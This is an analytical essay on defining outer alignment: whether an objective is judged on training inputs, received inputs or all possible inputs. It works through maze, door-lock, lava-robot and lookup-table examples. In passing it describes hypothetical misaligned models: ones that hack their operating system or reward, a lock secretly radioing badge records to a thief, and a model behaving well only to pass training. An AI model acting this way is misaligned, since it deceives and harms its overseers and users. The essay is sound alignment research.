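# Defining outer alignment: the inputs a system actually receives, or every input it could receive

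## What outer alignment means, and which inputs it is judged on

In AI safety research, outer alignment is a property of a machine-learning system's objective. The objective is the score that developers train the system to improve, either a reward to raise or a loss to lower. Roughly, an objective is outer aligned if any system that did as well as possible on it would behave as people want. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is the standard example of an objective that fails, because a system that excelled at it would turn everything within reach into paperclips. Researchers use the term to distinguish two ways training can go wrong. Developers can choose a bad objective, or they can choose a good one and still end up with a system that pursues something else, which is called inner misalignment.

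The rough definition is incomplete because it doesn't specify which inputs count. A system can do well on some inputs and badly on others, so we can't tell which systems do as well as possible until we know which inputs to judge them on. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term, answered in 2020 that they are the inputs the system actually receives over its existence. Others would count every input it could receive, or only those from its training. The choice changes which objectives count as outer aligned.

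*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. Its objective gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. Training produces the *model*, a neural network that turns an input (what the agent perceives of the maze) into an output (a move). Since the model determines a move for every situation, it amounts to a *policy*. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the network so that it scores better on a set of practice mazes. During *deployment*, people use the finished model, perhaps in mazes of another kind. *Generalisation* is how the model behaves in mazes that were not in its training data.

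Now suppose the doors in all the practice mazes happen to be red. A model that heads for doors and a model that heads for anything red would both get perfect scores there, so we couldn't tell them apart however much they practiced in those mazes. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first would go to the door and the second to the chair.

### From matching a goal to testing the best models

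In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal. They distinguished it from the inner alignment problem, which arises when a trained model itself searches for outputs that score well by some criterion of its own. The inner gap is between that criterion and the training objective. In the maze, the programmers want the agent to reach doors and reward it for reaching them, so there seems to be no gap between the training objective and their goal.

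Most people still meet the term in this form. *Outer Alignment*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, explains it as the problem of specifying a reward function that captures human preferences. This kind of explanation compares the reward function with human preferences, without reference to a model or its inputs.

In January 2020, Hubinger himself asked what it takes for a loss function to be "aligned" with a goal. He thought that requiring it to be exactly the quantity we want to maximise, up to constants, would set a very high and probably impossible bar. People ultimately care about whether the trained model is safe, and that depends on much besides the loss function, including the network's architecture and the training algorithm's inductive biases (its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others). That leaves the question of in what sense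 anyone can judge a loss function in isolation.

Hubinger had a practical reason for wanting to judge objectives separately from the training process. He argued that objectives tend to outlast the methods used to pursue them. For example, machine learning kept improving at image classification for years, even though the field soon replaced plain convolutional networks with better designs. A researcher who finds a good objective can therefore hope to keep it as methods change. This is a fair argument for working on objectives, but it does not yet show that there is any fact about whether an objective is aligned when nobody has specified how training will go. To get such a fact, Hubinger had to exclude generalisation, which he did by considering only models that achieve the best possible score.

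He called the resulting property "outer aligned at optimum". Let X be the set of inputs, Y the set of outputs, and 𝓜 the set of all functions from X to Y. A loss function L assigns a single real number to each model M in 𝓜, and lower is better. Write ℓ for the lowest value that L takes anywhere in 𝓜. Then:

> L is outer aligned at optimum if every M in 𝓜 with L(M) = ℓ is trying to do what people want.

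Many models may tie for the best score, and because the definition covers every one of them, a single bad model among them means the objective fails. Inductive biases affect which of the tied models a real training run would find, but they are deliberately left out of the definition. Hubinger agreed that "all functions" is obviously too large a class of models, but using it let him avoid building a particular architecture into the definition.

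One commenter replied that no loss function could meet this definition. Any optimal model could be given an extra routine that hacks the computer's operating system before the model returns its usual answer. The new model would map the same inputs to the same outputs, so it would have the same loss, but it would plainly not be aligned. Hubinger held that the inputs and outputs in the formula should include every channel through which the model can receive or affect anything, so the hack would count as an output. This rescues the definition, but it requires the loss function to penalise harmful behaviour on channels that an ordinary loss function doesn't cover.

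Why care about the optimum, when no practical training run will reach it? Hubinger's answer goes through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. A loss function may track what people want well enough at today's level of capability and come apart from it as better methods push the loss lower. Researchers distinguish four ways in which this happens:

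- *Extremal*: a correlation that held over ordinary cases fails at extreme values.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together without the measure producing the goal, so that pushing on the measure leaves the goal where it was.
- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus noise, and choosing the highest scores means choosing partly for noise.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with other aims games the measure.

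Hubinger argued that if the best-scoring models are known to be aligned, extremal and causal Goodhart failures are almost entirely ruled out, because the link between score and goal holds even at the highest scores. Regressional and adversarial failures can't occur at the optimum either, but they can still cause harm before training reaches it. A partly trained model might pursue a rough proxy for the objective, or might behave well in training only to get through it.

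This is a decent argument, but it applies only to the inputs over which someone has defined the optimum. The red-seeking agent already has a perfect score on the practice mazes, so optimizing harder on those mazes will not get rid of it.

### The inputs hidden in the formula

The January formula gives a whole function one number, L(M). Where does the number come from? In the simplest case, someone runs the model on a set of inputs S, scores each answer, and adds up the scores:

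> L(M) = the sum, over every input x in S, of the loss on M's answer to x.

Hubinger's definition leaves S implicit in L and never mentions it. Lukas Finnveden pointed out the omission a year later in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (2021). He wrote that defining optimal performance requires both a loss function and a distribution of data on which to evaluate it, and he found the distribution surprisingly awkward to specify.

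Hubinger's own usage in the months between shows how much this left open to interpretation. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assessed each proposal for outer alignment, which he explained in the introduction as whether people would like a model that really was trying to optimise the objective. The first proposal uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for actions) to train an agent in an environment that favours honesty and cooperation. He wrote that whether this proposal is outer aligned depends on how models that are optimal *in the training environment* behave in deployment, so here S contains only training inputs.

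A few pages later, Hubinger turned to imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a human who can consult the model while answering questions. If this process is repeated without end, it approaches a vast tree of humans consulting one another. Hubinger specified that it reaches this tree in the limit of a perfect predictor "over all possible inputs", with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so here S is all of X. He conceded, for a close variant of the proposal, that such a limit assumes an infinite training distribution, which nobody can have.

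The same maze objective would fail by the standard he used for reinforcement learning and pass by the standard he used for imitation. It would be unfair to criticize the paper heavily for this, because it set out to compare proposals, and each standard suits the proposal he applied it to.

### "Perfect training and infinite data"

Hubinger published *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* on 9 November 2020 to clear up confusion about inner alignment and related terms. Hubinger defines an objective as outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned.

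Intent alignment is a more precise version of "trying to do what people want". The word "trying" had puzzled a reader of the January version, since a literally optimal model should succeed. Hubinger answered that a model can be optimal for some objectives and still make mistakes. A perfect imitation of a tree of humans, for example, reproduces human errors, and he still wanted to be able to call it aligned. In the November version, an agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its *behavioural objective* takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. The behavioural objective is the goal that an ideal observer with unlimited data would infer from watching the agent.

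Part of this wording came from the comments on the post. Hubinger at first required only that the behavioural objective be "aligned with humans", and a commenter asked how well the agent was supposed to be pursuing it. A weak robot whose objective is to win at chess just plays good moves, but a stronger robot with the same objective might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger then tried defining intent alignment in terms of outer alignment. Another reader noticed that each term was now defined using the other, so he used optimal policies in the definition instead.

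Hubinger added a footnote specifying which inputs count, in reply to the question of which distribution the "infinite data" come from. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* now says that perfect training and infinite data mean that the model has optimal loss "on all data points that it ever encounters". The "infinite data" are therefore a finite list of the inputs the model receives for as long as it is in use.

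The same footnote has a separate clause for reinforcement learning, which requires the model to follow the optimal policy "on the actual MDP that it experiences". An MDP, or Markov decision process, describes an environment by its states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given only the current state and action. In the maze, a state is the layout and the agent's position, an action is a step, and the reward is 1 at a door. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward.

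Hubinger needed the extra clause because an agent's actions affect the inputs it receives later. When a model classifies photographs, each photograph has its own best answer, so we can check the answers one by one. In a maze, each step also determines what the agent will face next, so we have to score the whole route. Anyone who hopes to avoid counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened had things been different) still needs one here, because calling a route optimal means comparing it with what other routes *would* have earned, through corridors the agent never entered. The counterfactual is modest, since the corridors exist and the reward in them is usually clear.

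### Ngo's questions

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, was not satisfied with the footnote. He assumed Hubinger meant all the data points the model *could* encounter. Otherwise, he pointed out, a model could qualify by memorising answers, since it will only ever receive a finite number of inputs.

Hubinger said no, because "could ever encounter" was stronger than he needed and harder to define, "since it relies on a counterfactual". He required only that the model give the answer with the lowest loss for every input anyone actually gives it, at any point.

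This reply makes two claims, and the one about difficulty is right. The mazes the agent *could* encounter might mean the mazes its owners are likely to build, any maze that fits in a building, or any pattern of light that its camera can register. These sets are very different, and someone must choose among them and then say what the best move is in each case, including cases that no one will ever see.

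The received inputs, by contrast, form a definite set, but nobody knows what is in it when training ends, because it depends on how people will use the model. If one firm runs the maze agent in buildings with red doors and another runs it in buildings with blue doors, the agent will receive different inputs, and the same objective could in principle be outer aligned for one firm and not for the other. Hubinger's choice is therefore hard to apply in advance.

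His claim that he does not need the stronger condition is more contestable. If only actual conduct matters, it seems enough for a system to give the best answer to every input it ever receives. But Ngo's remark about memorisation suggests that more matters, because intent alignment concerns what a model is trying to do, and a list of answers may not be trying to do anything.

Ngo also asked whether by the "actual MDP" Hubinger meant only the one the agent experiences in training, or the one in deployment as well. He also asked in what sense there is an actual MDP, since the world is non-stationary, meaning that its workings change over time. Hubinger answered that he meant deployment, and agreed that this gets tricky. He wasn't worried about change over time, because one can include it in a more abstract state. For example, if someone rebuilds the maze every Monday, the date becomes part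 of the state, and the transition rule stays fixed. This standard technique works, but an agent in such a world may never be in the same state twice.

Hubinger did worry that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world. A reward of 1 for reaching a door is clear enough inside the mazes, but a city has curtains, cat flaps, garage shutters and doors painted on walls, and in many places there would be no fact about whether the agent had earned its reward. Without a defined reward there is no optimal policy, so the definition can't be applied. Hubinger allowed that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such situations. The same problem affects any definition that counts every possible input, since it needs the reward to be defined in even more places than his does.

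### Three definitions

Each proposal amounts to a choice of S.

| Definition | Inputs counted (S) | What one must know to apply it | First objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-inputs | Those the model meets in training | The training data or training environment, which developers have to hand | Models that tie for best in training can differ on anything new, so very few objectives pass |
| Received-inputs (Hubinger, November 2020) | Every input the system in fact receives, in training and deployment | The whole future course of the system's use | A model that has memorised the right answers counts as optimal |
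| All-inputs | Every input the system could receive | Which inputs are possible, and the best answer to each | It relies on a counterfactual, and the objective may give no score on remote inputs |

It is easy to get the word "stronger" the wrong way round here. Requiring optimal answers on more inputs is a stronger demand on a *model*, but it makes life easier for the *objective*. Suppose that each input has a best answer of its own, whatever other inputs are in S. Then every input added to S can only remove models from the group that ties for best. The smaller that group, the less likely it is to contain a bad model, and an objective passes when the group contains none. It follows that an objective which passes on training inputs alone also passes on received inputs and on all inputs, while one that fails on all inputs fails on the smaller sets too. The definitions can disagree only about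 objectives in between. (Where a model's answers influence which inputs arrive next, as in reinforcement learning, this neat ordering can fail.)

The door objective lies in between, because whether it is outer aligned depends on which mazes count. If only the practice mazes count, the red-seeking agent ties for best but ignores blue doors in deployment, so the objective fails. If every possible maze counts, that includes one with a blue door and a red chair. The red-seeking agent loses there, so only models that reach the door in every maze remain optimal. If only the mazes the agent receives count, the red-seeking agent is not optimal if it ever meets such a maze. If it never meets one, it stays among the best models, but it does no harm and behaves just like an agent that seeks doors.

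The choice of S also determines whether a failure counts as inner or outer. Hubinger and colleagues presented the red-seeker as a case of what they called pseudo-alignment, in which a model's own goal agrees with the objective on the training data but departs from it elsewhere. They considered this an inner alignment failure and saw no fault in the reward. John Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) defines the terms in a way that makes it an outer failure. For systems that finish training before deployment, Wentworth takes outer alignment to mean that good performance in the training environment is a good proxy for good performance in deployment, and he requires this to hold for all systems. The red-seeker performs well in training but not in deployment, so by his standard the people who chose the reward and the practice mazes have an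 outer alignment problem, which they could start to fix by painting some of the doors blue.

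## A model that has memorised the right answers

Ngo's remark about memorisation applies to almost any objective. Since a system only receives a finite number of inputs, someone could in principle write down the best answer to each one and build a model that looks the answers up. That model is optimal under Hubinger's received-inputs definition.

Another commenter thought that Hubinger's answer to Ngo had not dealt with this, and the follow-up amounts to a dilemma. An objective is outer aligned only if every optimal model is intent aligned, and a table of best answers is always one of the optimal models. If a table can never be intent aligned, perhaps because it isn't trying to do anything, then no objective is outer aligned. If a table can be intent aligned, then a system can count as intent aligned just by having the right entries for whatever people happen to ask, which seems very little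 to require of something we want to trust.

A position between the two sides of the dilemma is also possible, because some tables might be intent aligned and others not, depending on what is in them.

### A lock that never meets a fire

An electronic lock receives three yes-or-no facts whenever someone comes to a door: whether the person has a valid badge, whether it is working hours, and whether the fire alarm is ringing. Its owners want it to open for everyone in a fire, and otherwise only for badge holders in working hours. The objective gives the lock a point each time it correctly opens or stays shut. Throughout the lock's existence, people come to the door at all hours, but the alarm rings only during drills in working hours, when only badge holders come to the door.

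| Badge | Working hours | Alarm | Right answer | Received? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | open | yes |
| yes | no | no | stay shut | yes |
| no | yes | no | stay shut | yes |
| no | no | no | stay shut | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | open | yes |
| yes | no | yes | open | no |
| no | yes | yes | open | no |
| no | no | yes | open | no |

With two possible outputs for each of eight inputs, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. A perfect score on the five received inputs fixes five entries and leaves three free, so 2³ = 8 tables are optimal. One of these gives the right answer to all eight inputs, three have one wrong entry, three have two, and one has three, so it would keep the door shut in all three missing situations. Those situations never arise, so all eight locks open and close at the same moments.

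If we count all eight inputs, only the fully correct table is optimal. If we count only training inputs, and the developers trained the lock on just three of the five inputs it receives in ordinary use, then 32 tables are optimal, and 24 of them give the wrong answer for at least one of the other two.

*Machine Learning Foundations*, a university lecture course by Hsuan-Tien Lin, uses the same numbers to explain why learning is hard. Lin's learner sees the right output for five of eight possible inputs. Eight functions fit those five and disagree about the rest, and Lin concludes that learning anything beyond the data is doomed if any of the eight could be the true one. That matters for a learner because people want to use what it learns on the other three inputs. The lock will never receive those inputs, which is the best reason to think the disagreement between the eight tables is harmless.

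The worst of the eight tables can also be described by a short rule: open for badge holders in working hours and ignore the alarm. A lock that followed this rule would have memorised nothing, but it would give the same wrong answers as the table.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that only a system's actual outputs can hurt anyone. If there is never a fire, nobody is trapped, and the unused entries make no difference.

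This reply has some force, and it also weakens the complaint that the received-inputs definition requires too little, because the definition still requires something of the objective even if it requires little of the lock. Suppose the owners had given the lock a point for every visitor it kept out. The best-scoring table would then keep staff out every morning, and the objective would fail on received inputs alone. The paperclip objective would fail too, since the answers that produce the most paperclips are just as harmful when memorised.

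But the owners must choose a lock before they know whether there will be a fire. If they learned that a lock would trap people, they would hardly install it on the grounds that the building might never burn. The reply also fits badly with the rest of Hubinger's definition, which requires optimal models to be intent aligned. He uses a separate term, *impact aligned*, for an agent that takes no actions people would judge bad, and all eight locks are impact aligned if the alarm never rings in the missing situations. If actual outputs were all that mattered, he could have required impact alignment instead.

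Another reply is to restrict the class of models so that tables are not candidates. Hubinger thought the class of all functions was too large, and there is a good case for a narrower one. A later comment, *the loss function doesn't capture what you really want*, applies his definition to a reward for playing tic-tac-toe. Some models that are optimal for this reward set it to its highest value themselves, or repeatedly show themselves a won game. The reward is therefore not outer aligned, although according to the comment this isn't a problem in reality.

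Choosing the restriction is harder. A limit on size would exclude a table covering every possible question, but it may not exclude a table of only the questions the system receives, which is much smaller. A system that answers a billion questions needs at most a billion entries. A limit on complexity might do harm, because the rule that ignores the alarm is simpler than the rule the owners want. If the limit excluded only one of the two rules, it would exclude the good lock and keep the one that traps people.

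Any restriction based on what real training tends to produce would also make outer alignment depend again on the architecture and inductive biases, which Hubinger had left out. An objective might then be outer aligned for this year's networks but not for next year's.

A more promising reply appeals to intent alignment itself, which depends on the behavioural objective that an ideal observer would infer. (Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning.) All eight locks behave alike on the five inputs they receive, so an observer can't tell whether a lock's goal is "let staff through in working hours" or that goal with "and everyone in a fire" added. Even unlimited data won't help if it only repeats those five inputs. To tell the locks apart, the observer has to know what they *would* do if the alarm rang at night, which is the kind of counterfactual Hubinger wanted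 to avoid.

If we allow the counterfactual, we can give different tables different verdicts. The fully correct table can be intent aligned, and the one that would shut people in during a fire is not, at least if we don't excuse its wrong entries as innocent mistakes. But the owners' objective then fails, even though it gives a point for opening in a fire and has nothing wrong with it. It fails because most of the locks that are optimal on the received inputs have bad entries elsewhere, which is an odd reason to reject the objective, since it would have penalised those errors.

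Hubinger's definition depends on a set of inputs twice, first to decide which models are optimal and then to decide what those models are trying to do. The odd result comes from using only the received inputs for the first and every possible input for the second. If we use only the received inputs for both, the behavioural objective is not settled, and we can assess only what the model actually does. If we use every possible input for both, we have the all-inputs definition.

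It is sometimes easy to find out what a system would do with an input it never receives. If the system is a lookup table, we can read its entry for a fire at night. It is hard to choose which of these inputs to check and to decide what the right answers are.

### Block's conversation machine

Considering every possible input would rule out seven of the eight tables, but the remaining one would still be a lookup table. Does the same hold for a system more complex than a lock?

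In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. Block imagined a large team of programmers who record every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

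To make the conversation convincing, the programmers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine would then have a sensible reply to anything anyone could type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything clever it says, including any puns.

Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to a series of remarks, "whatever they may be". He included that phrase so that the view would cover what a questioner might have said as well as what they actually say. Widening the definition of outer alignment from received inputs to all possible inputs is the same step, and Block's machine passes both the narrower and the wider test. If the programmers record the best answer to every possible input instead of just a sensible one, the machine is optimal under the all-inputs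 definition.

Block argues that even the number of *possible* inputs over a limited time can be finite, including for a robot with senses. An intelligent Martian, for instance, could have eyes that pass on pictures made of black and white dots, and there are finitely many sequences of such pictures in an hour. Even if the inputs were infinite, the formula would still not exclude tables. A mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so in this sense Hubinger's class of all functions contains only tables, and the formula cannot represent how a model arrives at its answers.

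Nobody could build the machine by ordinary means. Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that logical possibility is enough, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. The same reply is available here, because Hubinger's definition covers all functions, whether or not anyone could build them.

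Block also considers an amended view, on which an intelligent system must respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He replies that accepting this amendment means conceding his point, because it places a condition on the processing inside the system. Similarly, people who exclude lookup tables from the class of models because of how they work may be right to do so, but they are no longer judging models only by their answers.

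Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, where he argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

For outer alignment, we may not need to settle whether a lookup table can try to do anything. If the table gave the right answer to every input, an ideal observer would infer a good goal from its answers, so the table would be intent aligned by Hubinger's test. It is odd to say that a table is trying to do what people want, but that doesn't make it dangerous.

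The memorisation objection therefore combines two complaints that should be kept separate. The first is that a model may give wrong answers to inputs it never receives. This counts against the received-inputs definition, whether the model is a table or follows a rule, and counting more inputs answers it. The second is that looking up answers isn't the same as trying to do what people want. Counting more inputs doesn't help with that, so the second complaint is no reason to prefer the all-inputs definition. The first seems more serious, because wrong answers are what would hurt someone if an unexpected input arrived.

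### Right answers and harmful computation

But a model's internal workings can also affect safety more directly. The optimal model that hacks the operating system before returning its usual answer is a problem for both definitions. In a later exchange with Hubinger, a commenter described a version in which the model does this on a single input.

Suppose the lock's chip has a radio, and on each input it can either stay silent or send the badge records to a thief. The objective scores only what the door does. If all eight inputs count, the objective fixes what the door does on every input but leaves the radio unconstrained, so there are 2⁸ = 256 optimal locks. Only 8 of them stay silent on all five inputs the lock receives. If only the received inputs count, there are 2,048 optimal locks, and 64 of them stay silent on those five. The share is one in 32 either way, so the all-inputs definition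 offers no protection against the leak.

Hubinger's remedy is to count every channel. For the lock, this means treating the radio as an output, and the owners must then also change the objective to penalise transmissions. Every optimal lock will then stay silent in use, under either definition. This is the right fix for the radio, but whoever writes the objective has to think of every channel, including heat, power use and timing. The list depends on the hardware as well as the model, since the same program might run on a chip with a radio in one building and without one in another.

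Hubinger accepted at least part of this burden. When a reader asked about a model that uses a security hole to hack its own reward, he said he would call this an outer alignment failure, because the ways a loss function can be hacked are part of its specification.

Lookup tables do rather well by this standard, because a device that only finds an entry and returns it has little opportunity to take over a computer while doing so. Models that do a lot of other computation before giving the right answer are more worrying.

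Some harms might have no effect outside the model. The commenter who raised the hacking example also mentioned "mind crimes", meaning wrongs done to minds that exist only inside a computation. A model might predict how someone will react by simulating the person in so much detail that the simulated person suffers. There might be no further output to penalise.

The commenter allowed that the objection might fail if the loss could depend on something besides the model's output. Some loss functions already do, because they include a regularisation term, which typically penalises large weights in the network. A loss that penalised harmful computation would go much further, and nobody in the exchange explained how to write one. Hubinger's formula would also have to change, because it treats two models that give the same answers as a single function with a single loss, and under the new loss their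 losses could differ.

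## A robot whose reward is wrong only where there is lava

The lock's owners wrote a sound objective and could still end up with a lock that would trap people in a fire. An unsound objective can go unnoticed for much the same reason. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to drive to a target. She expects grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. She doesn't consider that there might be lava. When the robot meets some, its terrain detector produces a meaningless output, the reward for driving on becomes arbitrary, and the robot may drive in.

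Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, brought this robot into the dispute about outer alignment in a comment on Wentworth's post. In his version, the reward gives +100 for lava. To work out the consequences on a small map, suppose the robot gets +10 for reaching the target, −1 for each step, and, by mistake, +100 the first time it enters lava. The lava damages the robot without stopping it. The robot may refuse to set out, which earns 0, but once it sets out it must go on to the target.

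The training map has no lava, and the best route takes four steps, so the robot earns 10 − 4 = 6. In deployment, the robot finds the same four-step route and also a six-step route through lava. The lava route earns 10 − 6 + 100 = 104, so a robot that maximizes this reward takes it.

Suppose Alice had written −100 for lava instead. The six-step route would earn 10 − 6 − 100 = −96, and the best robot would take the direct route. Nobody could tell the two rewards apart on the training map, because it has no lava and both rewards give 6 for the direct route.

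### The three definitions applied

If only training inputs count, the verdict depends on where we check whether the optimal robots behave well. On the training map, every optimal robot drives four steps to the target, so the reward passes. In the same discussion, Hubinger had proposed calling a model inner aligned if it behaves well according to the reward function, and a robot that collects +100 for entering lava meets that definition. Shah objected that it "seems bad" for the robot to count as both outer and inner aligned as it drives into the lava.

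We could instead look at what the robots do in deployment, as we did with the red-seeking maze agent. Alice's reward then fails, because the robots that are optimal in training include one that heads for lava whenever it can. The corrected reward, with −100 for lava, also fails, because the same robot ties for best in training under that reward too. Either way, Alice's mistake doesn't change the verdict.

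Hubinger's received-inputs definition does better if the robot actually receives a map with lava, because the mistaken reward then fails and the corrected one passes. The lava needn't be close by, since the bonus makes a detour of up to 100 extra steps worthwhile. If no map in the robot's working life has lava within that distance, all the optimal robots drive sensibly, and both rewards pass if we judge the robots by their behavior.

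If all possible inputs count, the mistaken reward fails, since a map with lava is possible. The corrected reward passes if maps can contain only grass, dirt, lava and targets, but fails if they can also contain a sleeping dog, because the robot would get more reward by driving over the dog than by taking an extra step to avoid it.

| Inputs that count | Lava +100 | Lava −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with behaviour judged in training | passes | passes |
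| Training, with behaviour judged where there is lava | fails | fails |
| Received, with no lava in reach | passes | passes |
| Received, with lava in reach | fails | passes |
| All maps with these four kinds of terrain | fails | passes |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to make the robot safe even though Alice's reward is faulty. Their robot treats the reward she wrote as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that the probability of her writing a particular reward is proportional to

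> exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that this reward produces in training),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Since the training map has no lava, what she wants the robot to do about lava has no effect on this probability. The robot therefore can't rule out that she hates lava, and it plans for the worst case. On our map, it compares 6 for the direct route with −96 for the lava route and drives straight to the target.

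Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation, with training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps that were 5% lava. With their method, the robot touched lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when they first had to classify each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could mistake lava for a target. The cautious robot had to work out what Alice wanted from ground it had already classified, which made it harder to find a reward that fitted and to judge how uncertain that reward was. Another drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

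This cautious robot doesn't maximize the reward Alice wrote, because it gets 6 when it could get 104. A system can therefore be safe with a misaligned objective if it doesn't fully optimize that objective.

### Luck and hindsight

If we judge a reward only on the inputs the robot receives, Alice's mistaken reward, like the maze objective at two different firms, may pass for a gardener in Kent and fail for a geologist in Iceland, though she was equally careless both times. The reward counts as aligned in Iceland too if the geologist never happens to visit a lava field. Philosophers have a similar worry about moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* discusses would-be murderers whom people judge differently because of how their attempts turn out, and calls this "resultant luck".

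The verdict also comes too late for Alice, who wants to know whether her reward is any good before she ships the robot.

One reply is that a definition can state what we are trying to achieve even if we need some other way to predict whether we will achieve it. Ethics has a well-known precedent. *Consequentialism* (2020), an overview of the theory that actions are right because of their consequences, separates this standard of rightness from the procedures people use to make decisions. Someone can accept the standard without calculating consequences each time they make a decision.

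I find this reply convincing about hindsight but less so about luck. According to the same overview, most consequentialists judge an action by what the agent could foresee, since nobody can know all of its actual consequences. A similar version of the received-inputs definition would count the inputs Alice could reasonably expect the robot to receive. That version would be more useful to her, but it would no longer be Hubinger's definition, and we would again have to decide which hypothetical inputs count.

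Luck also matters less when many people use a system. If one map in a thousand has lava within reach, a robot that sees ten maps has about a 1% chance of encountering lava. Ten thousand such robots would encounter it about a hundred times in total. So a widely used system will receive most of the fairly common inputs that cause failures, but it may not receive the rarest ones, which could be the most harmful.

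In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith draws a similar distinction for systems rather than objectives. He calls a system "practically aligned" if problems with its objectives don't make it misbehave on any input it will in fact receive. A "fully aligned" system meets the same condition on every input that the basic physical conditions of our universe allow. That includes very strange inputs, such as a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a lightning bolt all hitting the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond.

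Carlsmith says that we ultimately care about practical alignment. But he thinks full alignment is very desirable for safety, because it gives us practical alignment without having to predict or control the inputs. If a system's objectives would lead it to harm people in some possible circumstances, he considers that at least a red flag about the project.

This seems the right way to think about Alice's robot. The mistake may never harm the gardener in Kent, but it is still a reason not to use the reward, particularly as it would be easy to correct. Full alignment also needn't require a considered response to every strange situation. Carlsmith allows that a system might shut itself down in a controlled way, or ask someone for guidance, when it receives an input its designers didn't intend it to handle. Alice could reward her robot for stopping on unfamiliar ground. But it would still have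 to recognise the ground as unfamiliar, which the terrain detector failed to do in the original example.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth holds that outer alignment requires training performance to be a good proxy for deployment performance, and he supports this view with an example from biology. He treats evolution as a training process that selects for reproductive fitness. Birth control pills didn't exist in the environment where humans evolved, so wanting them didn't reduce our ancestors' fitness, but it does reduce fitness today. Wentworth calls this an outer alignment failure, because fitness in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for fitness in the modern one. Masturbation was available in the ancestral environment too. He presumes that it was slightly wasteful there and that more thorough optimisation by evolution would have removed it, so he calls it an inner alignment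 failure.

Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in deployment. If the policy was optimal in training, then training gave the highest score to a bad policy, and outer alignment failed. If it wasn't optimal, the optimiser failed to find something better. So if an objective is outer aligned in Wentworth's sense, inner alignment problems can come only from imperfect optimisation. His example is genes that raise their own chance of being inherited, which can persist even though they make the organism somewhat less fit.

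The argument is valid, but it relies on a very demanding definition. Ngo objected that developers can never reproduce every deployment situation in training. Wentworth's definition counts any bad behaviour caused by a difference between training and deployment as an outer alignment failure, so in practice nearly every problem will be one. For example, even the reward that penalises lava fails if Alice trains her robot only on lava-free maps.

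Wentworth answered that training and deployment don't have to be identical, as long as the system's architecture can handle the differences we care about. He mentioned methods that learn causal structure as a promising way to do this. That may well be good engineering advice, but it is hard to reconcile with his requirement that *all* systems that do well in training do well in deployment. A better architecture can help only if "all systems" means all the systems that architecture can produce, in which case outer alignment depends on the architecture as well as on the reward and the training maps.

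Ngo suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed because Wentworth was thinking of an objective together with an environment, while he was thinking of the objective alone. On Ngo's account, bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if the training reward, "or a natural generalisation of it", would have rewarded that behaviour highly. This definition classifies Alice's two rewards sensibly, because +100 would have rewarded driving into lava and −100 wouldn't. But it relies on a counterfactual, since the robot never met lava in training. It is also harder to apply to a reward that doesn't mention lava, because we then have to decide what its natural generalisation is.

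Hubinger replied that he too meant only the objective. He intended the expected reward that policies maximise to be taken over all the data, including deployment, whereas Wentworth had taken it over the training data. Wentworth later accepted that leaving generalisation errors out of outer alignment was reasonable, though he still found the names misleading. He restated his argument with an extra condition, so that a system is aligned if its objective is outer aligned, optimisation is complete and there is no generalisation error.

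Separating the objective from the training maps matters in practice because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. Suppose we add the missing inputs to training and leave the reward unchanged. Some blue doors in the practice mazes would help correct the red-seeking agent. But with some lava in Alice's maps, the +100 reward would teach her robot to seek lava more reliably, so she has to fix the reward first. Wentworth's definition hides this difference because it classes both cases as outer alignment failures.

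### Shah's alternative

Shah prefers to call an objective outer aligned if it encourages good behaviour on the training distribution (the situations that occur in training, weighted by how often they occur). Inner alignment, which he also calls robustness, then requires the trained policy to behave well on the deployment distribution.

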